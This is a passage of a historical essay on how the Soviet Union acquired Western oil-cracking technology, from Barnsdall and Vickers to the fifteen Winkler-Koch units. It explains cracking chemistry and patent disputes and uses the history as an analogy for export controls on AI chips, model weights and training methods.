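# How the Soviet Union acquired American oil-cracking technology, and what that suggests about controlling AI exports

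## Oil cracking, know-how and the question of control

Cracking is a refinery process that breaks the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones, so that a barrel of crude yields more gasoline. American companies made it profitable in the 1910s. In the 1920s and 1930s the Soviet Union, short of foreign currency and credit, bought cracking plants, drawings and the services of engineers who could run the plants from American and British firms. The US government first tried to stop part of this trade in December 1939, when Soviet refineries had already been running imported units for years.

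Since 2022 the United States has been trying to slow the spread of advanced artificial intelligence, above all to China, with export controls. These controls require government permission before goods, software or technical information go to a foreign country or person. Officials have to decide whether to withhold the processors, the finished models or the skill of the people who make them. Oil cracking involved a similar bundle for Soviet buyers and American sellers. It was a process technology, meaning the designs, equipment and operating knowledge needed to turn an input into a product on an industrial scale. How similar the two cases are depends a good deal on the technical details of cracking equipment, such as furnaces and pumps.

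### What a barrel yields

Crude oil is a mixture of hydrocarbons, molecules made of carbon and hydrogen. Small hydrocarbons boil easily and burn well in an engine, while large ones form thick liquids with high boiling points. For about half a century before 1910, refiners made gasoline only by distillation. They boiled the crude, cooled the vapor in steps and drew off the lightest part. Distillation separates the molecules without changing them, so the yield depends on the composition of the crude. According to expert testimony in the U.S. Supreme Court patent case *Universal Oil Products Co. v. Globe Oil & Refining Co* (1944), a typical crude from the middle of the United States might give 25 percent gasoline, 5 to 7 percent kerosene, 30 percent gas oil (a heavier fraction, close to diesel fuel) and the rest fuel oil. That is about ten and a half gallons of gasoline from a 42-gallon barrel.

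Cracking goes to work on the heavier fractions. Take hexadecane, a chain of sixteen carbon atoms that boils at about 287 °C. Heat can split it down the middle:

C₁₆H₃₄ → C₈H₁₈ + C₈H₁₆

The first product is octane, which boils at about 126 °C and belongs in gasoline. The second is octene. The original chain does not have enough hydrogen to complete both halves, so octene has a double bond between two of its carbons, which makes it an olefin. Many different reactions occur in a real furnace. Molecules break more or less at random, as LibreTexts' *Cracking Alkanes* points out, so any single equation shows only one of many possibilities.

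A chain reaction takes place inside the tubes. Heat breaks a bond between two carbon atoms, leaving two free radicals, which are fragments with an unpaired electron. A radical may pull a hydrogen atom off a neighboring molecule, which makes the first fragment stable and turns the neighbor into a radical, or it may split again and release an olefin. The chain ends when two radicals meet. Radicals seldom rearrange into branched shapes, so the products are mostly straight chains. According to Penn State's *Chemistry of Thermal Cracking*, this is why thermally cracked gasoline has a relatively low octane number, the measure of how well a fuel resists knocking (igniting at the wrong moment in the cylinder).

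Refiners can crack oil at a lower temperature by heating it for longer, or in less time by heating it to a higher temperature. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in *Gasoline Products Co. v. Champlin Refining Co* (1936), cracking starts at around 700 °F, and its speed roughly doubles with every further 20 degrees. Oil at 900 °F therefore cracks about 32 times as fast as oil at 800 °F, because the speed doubles five times.

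Cracking is difficult because, while some molecules break up, others join into heavier ones and leave solid carbon, called coke, on the hot metal. In the first commercial stills, which William Burton introduced in 1913, coke made the steel heat unevenly and weakened it in spots, and operators had to shut down after about 24 hours of cracking to scrape it out. Explosions and fires killed many people in the early plants. The Tenth Circuit judges observed that every process could crack oil. The hard part was running a plant long enough to make a profit without an explosion.

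### The path of the oil

The same judges described a unit at Enid, Oklahoma, built to the design of Winkler-Koch, the American engineering firm that would also sell to the Soviet Union. Outgoing vapors heat the fresh oil, which has already had its natural gasoline distilled off, and a low-pressure furnace then brings it to 640 °F. The oil joins a much hotter stream from a second furnace, where the cracking takes place, and both flow into a tall vessel called the vapor separator. The pressure there is far lower, so the lighter molecules flash into vapor and rise. In a similar Winkler-Koch unit, the pressure fell from 500 pounds per square inch in the furnace tubes to 26 in the separator. Tar and fuel oil leave at the bottom and are not recycled.

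The vapors then enter a tower that separates them by boiling point. Gasoline leaves at the top. Gas oil collects at the bottom, and a pump forces it into the cracking furnace, where it spends six minutes traveling through banks of tubes and heats up from about 580 °F to 930 °F (500 °C). The stream is 1 percent gasoline when it enters the furnace and 23 percent when it leaves, by which point most of it is a fast-moving foam of vapor and liquid. Oil that has not cracked enough goes through the furnace again, and at Enid this recycled oil made up 58 percent of the furnace's feed.

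Other designs gave the oil a separate reaction chamber. In the process that Carbon Dubbs patented, hot oil left the furnace tubes for wider, insulated tubes with little or no fire under them, and stayed there while vapor came off. Lawyers in the 1944 case compared this to a fireless cooker, a pot that finishes the stew after the cook has taken it off the flame. Coke that settles in a vessel without a fierce fire beneath it is a nuisance but not very dangerous. The Winkler-Koch unit had no such chamber, and most of its cracking took place in the furnace tubes. It limited coke through a short stay, high velocity, a feed free of heavy residue, and the cooler incoming stream, which slowed the reaction at the furnace exit. The stills at Enid ran for 51 days on average between cleanings. Removing residue made a large difference by itself. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Root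 Refining Co. v. Universal Oil Products Co* (1935) credits one earlier patent that removed it with extending runs from 36 hours to 17 days.

Dubbs units turned 40 to 50 percent of their gas oil into gasoline. For the barrel above, that adds five or six gallons to the original ten and a half. U.S. refineries now get 19 to 20 gallons from a barrel, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How many gallons of gasoline and diesel fuel are made from one...* The Science History Institute's *Cracking Down on Crude Oil* reports that thermal cracking converted only about 25 percent of the crude into gasoline as late as 1938. That figure is probably too low, because the court's experts expected the same yield from distillation alone.

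### Cars, tractors and aircraft

In the United States the customer was the motorist. The customer was less obvious in the Soviet Union, which had few private cars and a great many tractors. In *The Petroleum Industry of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1934), a paper for an American engineering institute, Soviet oil officials expected 250,000 tractors and 30,000 combines to work the fields that year. Most of those tractors ran on kerosene or on ligroin, a fraction between gasoline and kerosene.

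The CIA's *Prewar Pattern of USSR Petroleum Consumption* (1951) gives figures for 1936, which the agency compiled mostly from captured German and Japanese studies and did not evaluate. Farming took about 80 percent of the country's ligroin and 70 percent of its kerosene, but only 30 percent of its gasoline. Of the 760,000 tons of gasoline that farms used, tractors burned 60,000, combines 150,000, and trucks and cars the remaining 550,000. Off the farm, road traffic accounted for roughly 35 percent of national gasoline use, and the motorized army, the air force and civil aviation together for another 35 percent. The link between cracking and the tractor was therefore partly indirect, because a refinery that makes extra gasoline from gas oil can leave its kerosene for farms.

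Aircraft needed better gasoline as well as more of it. An engine that compresses its fuel mixture more gets more power from the same fuel, but it knocks unless the fuel has a high octane number. Gasoline from the Enid stills rated 65 to 70, which satisfied motorists in 1936. Military aviation soon needed a higher rating, which plants could achieve by using a catalyst as well as heat. The American government tried to withhold this later technology in 1939.

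### Equipment, designs and know-how

A buyer of cracking technology could obtain equipment (furnaces, tubes, pumps, towers), written designs and the legal right to use them, and know-how, which is practical knowledge of how to design, build or run something beyond what patents and drawings record. Soviet planners wanted all of these. After 1928 they relied mainly on technical-assistance agreements, under which a foreign firm supplied the state with designs, supervision and training for a fee. These agreements replaced concessions, which had let foreign firms operate enterprises on Soviet territory. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter in a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an unparalleled inflow of "skilled labor, technical data, and equipment" over the two years that followed.

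Modern export law makes much the same distinctions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Appendix 5* separates technical data (blueprints, formulae, manuals) from technical assistance (instruction, skills, working knowledge). Its definitions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. American rules are more detailed. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, covers spoken communications and even information a visitor picks up by looking.

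Dubbs's patent illustrates why the distinction matters. An American patent gave an inventor seventeen years of monopoly in return for a description full enough for a skilled person to practice the invention. Dubbs described the tubes, the temperatures, the pressure and a pump, but he left out the fast, turbulent flow that kept coke from settling in the hot tubes in working refineries. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that a builder who took the patent to call for cracking in the furnace tubes might choose short tubes and a slow flow, and would presumably end up with coke. Another engineer in the field blamed the failure of a similar apparatus on the lack of a strong enough pump.

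The justices were deciding how much the patent covered, not how technology moves between countries. An experienced refiner would probably have noticed the gap. In a separate dispute, two patent applicants, Howard and Loomis, told the Patent Office that they didn't need to specify temperatures and pressures because people skilled in cracking already knew the right ones and how to reach them. An industry full of such people can work from patents that omit these details, but a country with few of them can own a complete set of patents and still lack the knowledge the patentees took for granted.

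The legal right to use a design is the part of a purchase that a sovereign buyer can most easily do without, because an American patent has no force in Baku.

### Chips, weights and training methods

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models. Like a furnace, it is equipment that customs officers can count and stop at a border. It differs from a furnace in two ways. A customer abroad can rent a chip over a network without taking delivery, and a customer who has one is still far from being able to make another, because that requires an extremely complex fabrication plant.

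Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Some developers let anyone download theirs, and these models are called open-weight. Like a written design, weights cost almost nothing to copy. But an engineer with a blueprint still has to build the refinery, while anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model immediately. They still don't learn from the weights how to train the next model.

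Training methods are the data preparation, algorithms, settings and engineering practice that go into producing a model. They come closest to know-how, though part of them is written down in papers and in code that another team can run unchanged. Nobody learned to build a cracking furnace by studying gasoline, but a developer can give a new model some of the abilities of an existing one by training it on that model's outputs, a technique called model distillation.

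### Two kinds of economic pressure

People who discuss these trades often don't say whether economic pressure falls on the buyer or the seller, though the effects differ. A buyer that lacks currency, credit or a lawful supplier has reason to copy the technology, haggle and buy fewer units than it wants. A seller that lacks other customers has reason to include drawings and training in the sale.

An inventor who needs money will listen to almost any customer, and by 1933 Eugène Houdry, the French engineer behind the first commercial catalytic cracking process, was in that position. A corporate merger and the Depression had left the process without a committed backer, and he was spending family money to promote it. According to the Science History Institute, oil companies praised the process, but none would pay for it until Sun Oil came in later that year.

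An export control deliberately puts pressure on the buyer. If the forbidden customer was a large one, the control may also put pressure on the country's own exporters, and the government then has to deal with them too.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to a cracking unit in 1929, a machine tool during the Cold War and a set of weights in 2026.

1. How many firms could supply the technology? Until 1920 Standard Oil of Indiana owned or licensed every cracking plant in the United States. By 1924 and 1925, the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1931), the four leading patent owners accounted for only 55 percent of capacity, and twenty-one independent processes shared the rest. The justices were looking for a monopoly at home and did not ask who was willing to export. Still, a foreign buyer turned away by one firm had other doors to try.

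2. How much was already published? No fundamental patent covered cracking. An American had patented a way of cracking oil in 1860, with kerosene in mind, and the Russian engineer Vladimir Shukhov patented a cracking process in 1891. Where the principle is public, a control can reach only the parts that are not.

3. Could the buyer copy the equipment? This depends on the buyer's steel mills and machine shops as much as on the thing itself. It is also a matter of degree. Absorption, the buyer's progress from running imported technology to repairing, copying and improving it without help, can stall at any stage.

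4. Did people have to come with it? Most of the foreign engineers had left the Soviet Union by 1932, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, and until 1941 most industrial sectors grew by installing and expanding the Western plants they had left behind. That covers Soviet industry in general, and refineries may have fared better or worse. If it holds for them, the buyers needed foreigners badly, for a few years.

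5. Did control begin before or after the sale? A government that acts late can still hold back spare parts, advice and the next generation of the technology. It cannot recall a plant, or make an engineer forget how to run one.

### What one case can establish

A single case can refute a general claim, such as the claim that a poor country without a modern engineering industry cannot take over an advanced process. A well-documented case can also reveal a mechanism that nobody would have guessed from theory, such as how a patent can be legally complete and still leave a builder with clogged tubes. But the Soviet purchases alone do not show how often buyers succeed, or whether oil technology was easy or hard to pass on, and anyone who picks this case today already knows how it turned out.

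The record is also limited because no American control existed for most of the period, so the success of the Soviet purchases is not evidence that controls fail. It shows what a determined buyer managed when sellers were free to sell. To judge what an American ban in 1929 would have done, we have to imagine Soviet engineers working from published patents and Shukhov's early work, with firms from other countries perhaps filling some of the orders. They might well have mastered cracking anyway. An export control affects how many years that takes, and no contract or court ruling records how long it would have been.

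## 1920 to 1929: the first purchases from Western oil firms

When the Red Army occupied Baku in April 1920, Soviet Russia was close to running out of fuel. Railroads had converted their locomotives to burn wood, and the trains still running moved at less than four miles an hour. The Bolsheviks then nationalized the oil industry. *Baku at All Costs* (Brinegar, 2014) reports that drilling at Baku had stopped, that fire had destroyed the fields and factories at Grozny, the second oil center, in 1917, and that much of the surviving equipment was out of date after years of neglect before the First World War.

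As late as 1930, the Soviet Union had about 95 million barrels of yearly refining capacity in shell stills, which are large closed kettles heated over a fire. All of them were built before the revolution, and they produced kerosene and heavier oils rather than gasoline, according to Sutton (1971), in *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development 1930 to 1945*. Historians dispute Sutton's larger thesis, that the West supplied nearly all Soviet technology, but his details on refineries come largely from State Department files and the trade press.

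Engineers were scarce too. At Maikop, a smaller field in the northern Caucasus, Nikolai Sorokin was manager, chief engineer and geologist. In September 1925 he wrote to a senior official that he was alone because some colleagues had quit and the rest were on leave. He also wrote that his board had put a man with seventeen years of chronic alcoholism in charge of drilling. Sorokin had already resigned and wanted a transfer, so he had reason to exaggerate. His letter appears in Yevdoshenko's edition of oilmen's letters, *Самостоятельности нет, а остается на нас ответственность за эту мнимую самостоятельность*. The title comes from another letter writer, Iosif Kosior, who complained that his trust had no independence, only responsibility for an imaginary independence.

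Kosior ran Grozneft, the state trust that managed the Grozny fields. In May 1922 he reported that workers with large families were eating grass, and that the stores could not supply half the items on his list of materials. By July he was going to bed afraid that the refinery pumps would fail before morning.

### Gasoline for foreign customers

Kosior thought he could get out of this situation by selling gasoline and oil abroad. In 1922 his superiors insisted on handling the sales, and he estimated that their commissions on selling oil and buying supplies would take about a quarter of what he exported. He wrote that a capitalist competitor paid 2 to 5 percent. He repeatedly asked to resign, but they kept him until 1926.

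He was more cheerful in his letter of March 1925. Cheap improvements at the refineries had given him more gasoline and kerosene, and less fuel oil, from the same crude. The home market took all the kerosene, and he hoped to sell the gasoline abroad. The foreign currency that gasoline could earn helps explain why a country with so few cars wanted cracking plants. Ivan Strizhov, a veteran of the Grozny fields, made the same argument about the gasoline recoverable from natural gas. According to *Grozny Research Institute as the Industrial Integrated Scientific Institution in the World* (Daukaev, Akhmadova and colleagues, 2021), he wanted to stop burning this gasoline, collect it in tanks and sell it for foreign currency.

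Oil was only one of the goods that paid for imports. American Heritage's *How America Helped Build Soviet Machine* describes how the government drove peasants to supply grain, timber and minerals, which it exchanged for foreign technology. But oil exports recovered quickly, and by January 1925 they were too large for the world market to ignore, according to *Russian Oilfield Developments* (Thompson, 1925), a paper for an American engineering institute. Some filling stations in Germany sold Soviet gasoline until the Second World War.

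### Trade without recognition

The United States did not recognize the Soviet government until November 1933. The Bolsheviks had repudiated the tsars' foreign debts in 1918 and seized foreign property. The British alone had invested about £17 million in the oil fields by the time of the revolution, according to *How Britain Lost Control*, a newspaper account from 1932. Investors who had lost money this way were reluctant to lend more, and the State Department discouraged long-term American loans.

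Ordinary trade stayed legal, and no American official had to approve the sale of technical drawings or pumps. A Soviet trust could buy an American drilling rig if it paid cash or persuaded the manufacturer to extend credit. This credit was short-term, and it was expensive because the seller carried the risk. The cost put considerable economic pressure on the buyer.

Soviet leaders hoped that oil would ease the pressure. Brinegar argues that they valued it chiefly as a political tool for gaining diplomatic recognition, foreign investment, hard currency and trade agreements. They offered concessions to foreign firms, at first with little success. In February 1921, when a member of the British Parliament asked about concessions at Baku and Grozny, Andrew Bonar Law replied for the government that, as far as anyone knew, nothing had come of the talks (Hansard, 1921).

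From May 1924, Soviet organizations had a permanent buyer in the United States, the Amtorg Trading Corporation. The Soviet state secretly controlled Amtorg, a commercial company with an office in New York. Azneft, the trust that ran the Baku oil fields, had to conduct all its business with American companies through Amtorg. American manufacturers could therefore deal with a company in their own country instead of a government that the United States did not recognize.

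### The Barnsdall contract

The most important early deal in oil came before Amtorg existed. *Использование опыта США в реконструкции советской нефтяной промышленности в 1920–30-е гг* (Shpotov 2006), an article on how the Soviet oil industry used American experience, traces the deal to a trip Alexander Serebrovsky made to Turkey. Serebrovsky, a Bolshevik and mechanical engineer with a Belgian diploma, had taken charge of the Azneft trust in May 1920. The following year Lenin allowed him to sell some oil products abroad on his own responsibility and to buy necessities for the trust. In Turkey he met Mason Day, head of the American oil company International Barnsdall Corporation, and a drilling engineer named Morris.

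Morris came to Baku to advise and was horrified to find crews hauling oil out of the wells in long buckets instead of pumping it, while valuable gas escaped into the air. Azneft ordered a few rotary rigs and pumps from abroad and tried to run them without help. Serebrovsky later called those attempts makeshift and very timid.

In September 1922 Azneft and Barnsdall signed a fifteen-and-a-half-year contract. Barnsdall would drill wells, produce oil, deliver equipment and teach Soviet workers to use it. Azneft would pay 60,000 gold rubles for each well, about $31,000 at the gold parity, and then 20 percent of the well's oil. All the drilling equipment would pass to Azneft when the contract ended. A party of engineers and officials prepared to sail from New York in January 1923 with the State Department's approval, according to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *American Party for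 Baku*. Day boasted that Americans would dominate the Baku fields for at least fifteen years.

The parties ended Barnsdall's contract with Azneft on August 30, 1924, after less than two years. Barnsdall had fallen behind on deliveries and Azneft on payments, but Shpotov considers these failures a pretext. He thinks the Soviet leadership had decided to remove the Americans from the fields and learn their methods in other ways. The timing supports this view, because Strizhov had drawn up a detailed plan for study trips to the United States in mid-1924. However, Azneft's inability to pay was also a good reason to end the contract.

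Barnsdall's was one of many such arrangements. Sutton counted more than 350 foreign concessions in the Soviet Union during the 1920s, in conclusions republished in 2010 as *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development*. The count covers all industries, and the concessions ranged from large mines to small workshops.

### What engineers could learn by visiting

Under Strizhov's plan, each specialist would see as many American plants as possible but study only one question in depth. He took the Japanese as his model. After 1912, he wrote, they had sent whole detachments to study every branch of the American oil business, and they now made everything they needed themselves. He wanted Soviet visitors to study mining law, pipelines, tankers and the distribution of oil products as well as machinery. "We must take what is ready-made," he told his colleagues, but he also said that experiments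 at home should continue.

Serebrovsky made the most important of these trips in 1924. He met John D. Rockefeller Sr., agreed to cooperate with him, and addressed an international congress of oilmen in Tulsa, Oklahoma. American acquaintances nicknamed him the Soviet Rockefeller. He also got permission to study production on site and worked in the oil fields as an ordinary laborer. The book he published in 1925 has more than 300 pages on American equipment and methods, with many drawings and photographs. American companies had let a competitor's chief executive record all this, evidently because they saw him as a customer.

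His shopping list included drilling rigs, deep-well pumps, plants to recover gasoline from natural gas, refineries and pipelines, all based on the best American models. For refining, he wanted the cracking process, a lubricating-oil plant at Batum on the Black Sea, and a gasoline plant under American license and patents. He wrote that all of it was necessary, whatever the financial difficulties.

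Azneft bought the equipment partly on credit, which suppliers granted against its future profits. Ordering pumps, pipes and motors from the United States would have been cheaper and simpler, but the government wanted to build up Soviet machine works. Azneft therefore had to order at home whatever Russian factories could make, which covered much of what it needed. Serebrovsky preferred to have new types of equipment made in Baku, where he could watch the quality. The Lieutenant Schmidt works there was to make large numbers of deep-well pumps on American machine tools. This was slower than importing pumps, but it left less for a foreign government to cut off later.

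Serebrovsky got most of what he wanted in drilling. According to Shpotov, Baku's crews had finished switching to new drilling equipment by the middle of the decade. *Oil Industry of USSR in Late 1920s — 1930s* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2020) quotes a 1933 memorandum in which Serebrovsky and the geologist Ivan Gubkin told the commissar of heavy industry that the oil industry had "Americanized" itself before the first five-year plan began, though Serebrovsky was judging his own work. Soviet oil output did nearly triple between 1922 and 1929, but part of that growth was recovery from the low output of 1922.

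Refining changed more slowly, and the trust's internal organization hardly changed at all. Serebrovsky admired Standard Oil of California, whose headquarters left daily decisions to local managers, and he wanted the head of each field to run it without waiting for instructions. But Soviet law required Azneft to get specific permission from Moscow each time it wanted to expand a plant or lease a building. In 1930 the government merged all the oil trusts into a single organization.

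### How Azneft ran out of money

*Alexandr Serebrovskiĭ and the Modernization of the Soviet Oil Industry* presents Serebrovskiĭ's program as initially successful, but Azneft became increasingly insolvent as the decade went on.

Part of the trouble was how the state sold its oil. From 1922 a separate state monopoly, the Oil Syndicate, marketed the products of all the trusts at home and abroad, so the trust that had to pay for American rigs did not control the revenue from the oil those rigs produced. The Syndicate charged low official prices at home and undercut its rivals abroad. It also tended to hold back the money it owed the trusts, which left them short of working capital. Serebrovsky complained that his industry received 25 percent too little for its oil and paid double for its supplies.

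But Grozneft sold through the same syndicate, and in a March 1925 letter Kosior called its finances favorable. His refinery improvements had cost little. A single letter is weak evidence, but it suggests that the scale of Serebrovsky's ambitions contributed to Azneft's losses. A buyer under this kind of financial pressure can keep importing technology for years if a government keeps it from going bankrupt.

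### Stills for Batum, Baku and Grozny

New refining equipment began to arrive in quantity in 1927, first from the German firms Borman, Pintsch and Wilke and then from British and American companies. The firms built modern shell stills as well as pipe stills, which heat oil as it flows through tubes in a furnace. This first wave of foreign construction lasted until 1932 or 1933. By Sutton's count, it added about 96 million barrels of yearly capacity, doubling what the country had before. That total includes lubricating-oil and cracking plants as well as ordinary distillation.

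Soviet propagandists were open about where the stills came from. In 1931 the magazine *U.S.S.R. in Construction* ran a piece called "Mister Graver, Who Became Comrade Graver." Graver was an American manufacturer, and the piece listed the makers of other units as foreign children whom Soviet oil workers had adopted.

In 1927 the Standard Oil Company of New York built a kerosene plant with a capacity of 50,000 tons at Batum, the port at the end of the route from Baku. Time.Graphics' *This was the first United States investment in Russia since the Revolution* reproduces a passage about the plant from Sutton's first volume. Standard also ran the plant, under a lease arrangement with Azneft and a three-year contract, and loaded its own tankers with kerosene for the Middle East and the Far East. The claim in the page's title is doubtful, because Barnsdall had agreed five years earlier to bring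 equipment to Baku. Sutton was not certain what Standard had built. The captions on at least ten photographs variously describe a refinery, a kerosene plant and a fuel-oil plant, and he presumed that they all show the same plant.

Standard wanted kerosene for its eastern customers. An American naval intelligence report of May 1928 accused Soviet agents of using bribes and threats to take those customers away. If the report was right, Standard was helping to equip a rival that was competing for the same customers. Sutton found no evidence that Azneft made any parts for the Batum refineries. Their designs, equipment and supervision all came from abroad.

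### The Vickers units

None of these stills cracked oil. Vickers, the British engineering and armaments company, built three cracking units at Baku and Grozny in 1928 and 1929. A Professor Andreyev, writing in a trade journal in 1934, called the Vickers refinery the first industrial cracking plant in the Soviet Union. He wrote that the ability to crack oil in the liquid phase was "in the main acquired" there. In liquid-phase cracking, high pressure keeps most of the oil from turning to vapor while it cracks. Soviet plants of the period worked at 40 to 50 atmospheres and up to 490 °C.

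The Vickers design had an unheated reaction chamber after the furnace, as the Dubbs process did. The furnaces at the two sites differed. Abubakarova reports in *Improvement of Thermal Cracking Units of Various Systems* that the one at Grozny had longer tubes, and air channels under the hearth to cool it. Engineers had added the channels after the hearth and lower walls overheated. The Grozny plant produced gasoline, and in 1931 and 1932 researchers also used it to experiment with a different method, cracking in the vapor phase.

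In late 1928, Amtorg also ordered three double units of the Jenkins type from the Graver Corporation. One went to Grozny, where it started up in 1930 with a capacity of 90,000 tons of oil a year, and two went to Azneft at Batum. A Jenkins unit had a propeller inside the still to keep the oil moving, and operators added slaked lime to the feed. Both features were supposed to lengthen the runs between cleanings, but Abubakarova reports that runs lasted only three to six days and were followed by up to five days of scraping out coke, so the equipment ran only about half the time.

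### Russian patents and Russian plants

Andreyev's claim that cracking arrived with Vickers leaves out an earlier plant. In 1912 the Russian engineer S. K. Kvitko patented a process that cracked oil continuously under pressure, recovered heat and sent uncracked oil through again. In 1917 the Mining Department approved money for a plant at Baku under his direction, but his death and the revolution ended the project. Azneft revived the design in 1924, and the plant started on July 19, 1927, before any of the Vickers units.

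After a restart in January 1929, it ran for 13 days without stopping, processing about 130 tons of fuel oil a day and turning a quarter of it into gasoline. At that rate, with no stoppages, it would have processed about 47,000 tons a year, roughly half as much as the Jenkins unit at Grozny. The 13-day run was longer than the Jenkins runs, although Abubakarova may be comparing one good run with ordinary ones. It was far shorter than the 51 days that the Winkler-Koch stills averaged at Enid, but those stills had a much easier feed. Andreyev may still be right that most Soviet operators learned their trade on the British equipment.

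Russian claims to have invented cracking first usually rest on Vladimir Shukhov's patent of 1891. Popular accounts add, generally without evidence, that this patent helped overturn Standard Oil's patent on the Burton process. The only two units of the Shukhov-Kapelyushnikov system, named after him and the engineer Matvey Kapelyushnikov, were built at Baku in 1931, with a combined capacity of 2.1 million barrels a year.

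It is hard to say how much of that system was Shukhov's. Sutton thought Soviet engineers had apparently derived it from the Vickers units, based on Andreyev's remark about where they had learned liquid-phase cracking. But Abubakarova describes Shukhov's installation as the first Soviet plant for vapor-phase cracking. If that is correct, it cannot have been a plain copy of the liquid-phase Vickers units, though the builders may well have used what they had learned from them about furnaces and pumps.

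Azerbaijan International reports that the plant made aviation gasoline of 90 to 95 octane. That is hard to believe for 1931, because according to Sutton, Soviet refineries could not make even 87-octane aviation fuel before the American plants of the late 1930s. Sutton inferred from the lack of further orders that the Shukhov system worked less well than its American rivals. Planners may also have preferred to repeat one design, and by then they had chosen Winkler-Koch's.

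The Soviet Union was buying cracking plants from an armaments company in 1928, even though Russia had had a cracking patent since 1891. Much of the explanation is commercial. In 1891 refiners sold kerosene, and gasoline was a nuisance, so nobody had a reason to spend money on making more of it. The American patent of 1860 also took half a century to lead to a profitable industry, so an idle patent is weak evidence that Russian engineers were backward.

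By the 1920s the Americans had more than a decade of experience running cracking plants daily, which motorists had paid for. Shukhov's 1891 patent predated the lessons of that experience. Soviet chemists were not far behind in theory. In 1928 A. N. Sakhanov, the first director of the new oil research institute at Grozny, and M. D. Tilicheev published a book on liquid-phase cracking. Daukaev and colleagues, most of whom work in Grozny, say the book confirms that Grozny was first in the science of the process. The Soviet Union nevertheless acquired 23 foreign cracking units, eight of which stood in Grozny.

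Kvitko's plant gives a rough idea of what Soviet engineers could have done without buying from foreigners. They could crack oil on an industrial scale using a Russian design, even though Azneft was short of money and machine shops and was rebuilding everything else at the same time. They took three years to start one plant and another year and a half to reach that 13-day run. The fifteen Winkler-Koch units that came next were built in about two years.

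## 1929 to 1932: the Winkler-Koch contract and the patent lawsuits

Fred Koch, a Texan born in 1900, earned a chemical engineering degree from MIT in 1922. He worked for the Texas Company at Port Arthur, then became chief engineer of an oil company on the Isle of Grain in Kent, England. In 1925 he joined a classmate at a small engineering firm in Wichita, Kansas. The classmate left the same year, and the firm took the name Winkler-Koch. The other partner, Lewis Winkler, had worked for Universal Oil Products, the company that owned the Dubbs cracking process. The plants he and Koch sold looked very much like Dubbs plants.

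Universal sued Winkler-Koch for patent infringement in 1929. By about 1932 Winkler-Koch had supplied most of the Soviet Union's cracking capacity. The dates only partly support popular accounts of the Koch family, in which the lawsuits shut Koch out of the American market and drove him to Soviet customers.

### Fifteen units

Winkler-Koch designed and supplied fifteen units to make gasoline from Russian gas oil and fuel oil. Their combined capacity was almost 20 million barrels a year, according to figures Sutton took from *The Petroleum Times*, a trade journal. That is about 3,650 barrels a day for each unit. Kvitko's plant at Baku handled roughly a quarter as much as one of these units.

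Refinery capacity normally means the amount of oil going in. If a quarter to a half of that oil came out as gasoline, fifteen units running at full capacity would have made roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million tons a year. The CIA's figures for 1936 imply that the whole country used about 2.5 million tons of gasoline that year. The estimate is crude because nobody knows how long the units were down for cleaning, but it gives an idea of how much one order mattered.

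Sutton put Winkler-Koch's share of Soviet cracking capacity in the 1930s at about 85 percent. That is probably a little high, even for 1932. In his table, Soviet builders account for 8.4 percent of that year's capacity. If the two Shukhov-Kapelyushnikov units, at 2.1 million barrels, were all of that 8.4 percent, the national total was 25 million barrels and Winkler-Koch's share was just under 80 percent. Sutton warned that his data were incomplete and that he trusted only the general order of magnitude. The share probably fell after 1936, when other American firms also built cracking plants in the Soviet Union.

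Russian workers and engineers built the units under the supervision of Winkler-Koch's construction engineers. Winkler-Koch operators were in charge of the test runs and trained the Russian operators on the job. The Soviet side accepted the fifteenth unit only fourteen months after the first started up, an average of one more unit each month. Using a single supplier must have helped, since an operator who had learned on one unit could probably run the next.

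*The Petroleum Times* reported that the buyers had accepted the last unit "with all guarantees fulfilled," which sounds like the seller's own version. Werner Hofmann was chief engineer of the Max B. Miller company, another American firm working in the Soviet oil industry. He gave a less favorable account in interviews that ended up in State Department files. In December 1931 he described a refinery job with a thousand leaks where there should have been ten or twenty at most. In November 1932 he said the lubricating-oil plant he had supervised at Baku had cost $5 million but had only $25 worth of maintenance tools. He could not get rags to wipe up oil, so he bought cloth himself, and the workers took it to make clothes for their children.

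Hofmann was describing a different kind of plant, and by then he detested the Soviet government, but the same trusts also ran Winkler-Koch's units. A cracking unit could pass its tests with the Americans present and still run badly a year later for lack of tools.

Sources give different dates for the Winkler-Koch deal. Sutton dates the fifteen units to 1931 and 1932. Koch's biographers say he signed Soviet contracts in 1929, and some say he traveled to the Soviet Union in 1928. These dates are compatible if he first visited in 1928, signed in 1929, and built the units in 1931 and 1932. Jiang and Weber (2024), in *Who Collaborates with the Soviets?*, list American firms that signed technology agreements with the Soviet state. They could not date Winkler-Koch's agreement, but they found the firm in a 1931 trade handbook, so it had probably signed by then.

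Sutton gives no price for the fifteen units, and neither of the two technical-assistance agreements he reprints involves Winkler-Koch. Under a later refinery contract, the Soviet side owed the American firm Alco Products half the price of the equipment on delivery to the dock in New York and the other half when the plant was fully operating. If Winkler-Koch had similar terms, it had a strong reason to stay until the Russian operators could run the units.

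### Burton, Dubbs and Egloff

Universal's case against Winkler-Koch depended on how each generation of cracking plants had dealt with coke. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Oil Products Co. v. Globe Oil & Refining Co.* (1944) contains a short history of the problem. William Burton's still was a plain tank. Workers pumped in 8,250 gallons of gas oil, heated it for about 12 hours to between 700 and 750 °F, and cracked it for another 24 hours at 75 pounds per square inch. Heating the oil and cleaning out the coke took about half the operating time.

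The Burton-Clark process of 1915 moved the fire from the tank to a separate coil of tubes, through which the oil circulated. But the heavy residue, the part that turns to coke most readily, circulated too. The process in the next important patent, Trumble's, drew off some of the residue on each pass. Carbon Dubbs's process, which he first demonstrated in a pilot plant at Independence, Kansas, in 1919, drew off all of it, so only fresh oil and condensed vapor went back through the hot tubes.

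| Process | Length of a run | Gasoline, as a share of the oil going in |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | about 24 hours | 25–28% |
| Burton-Clark | up to 36 hours | 30–32% |
| Trumble | up to 17 days | 28–30% |
| Dubbs, 1944 opinion | 10 to 20 days | 40–50% |
| Dubbs, 1935 opinion | 25 to 40 days | 47–52% |

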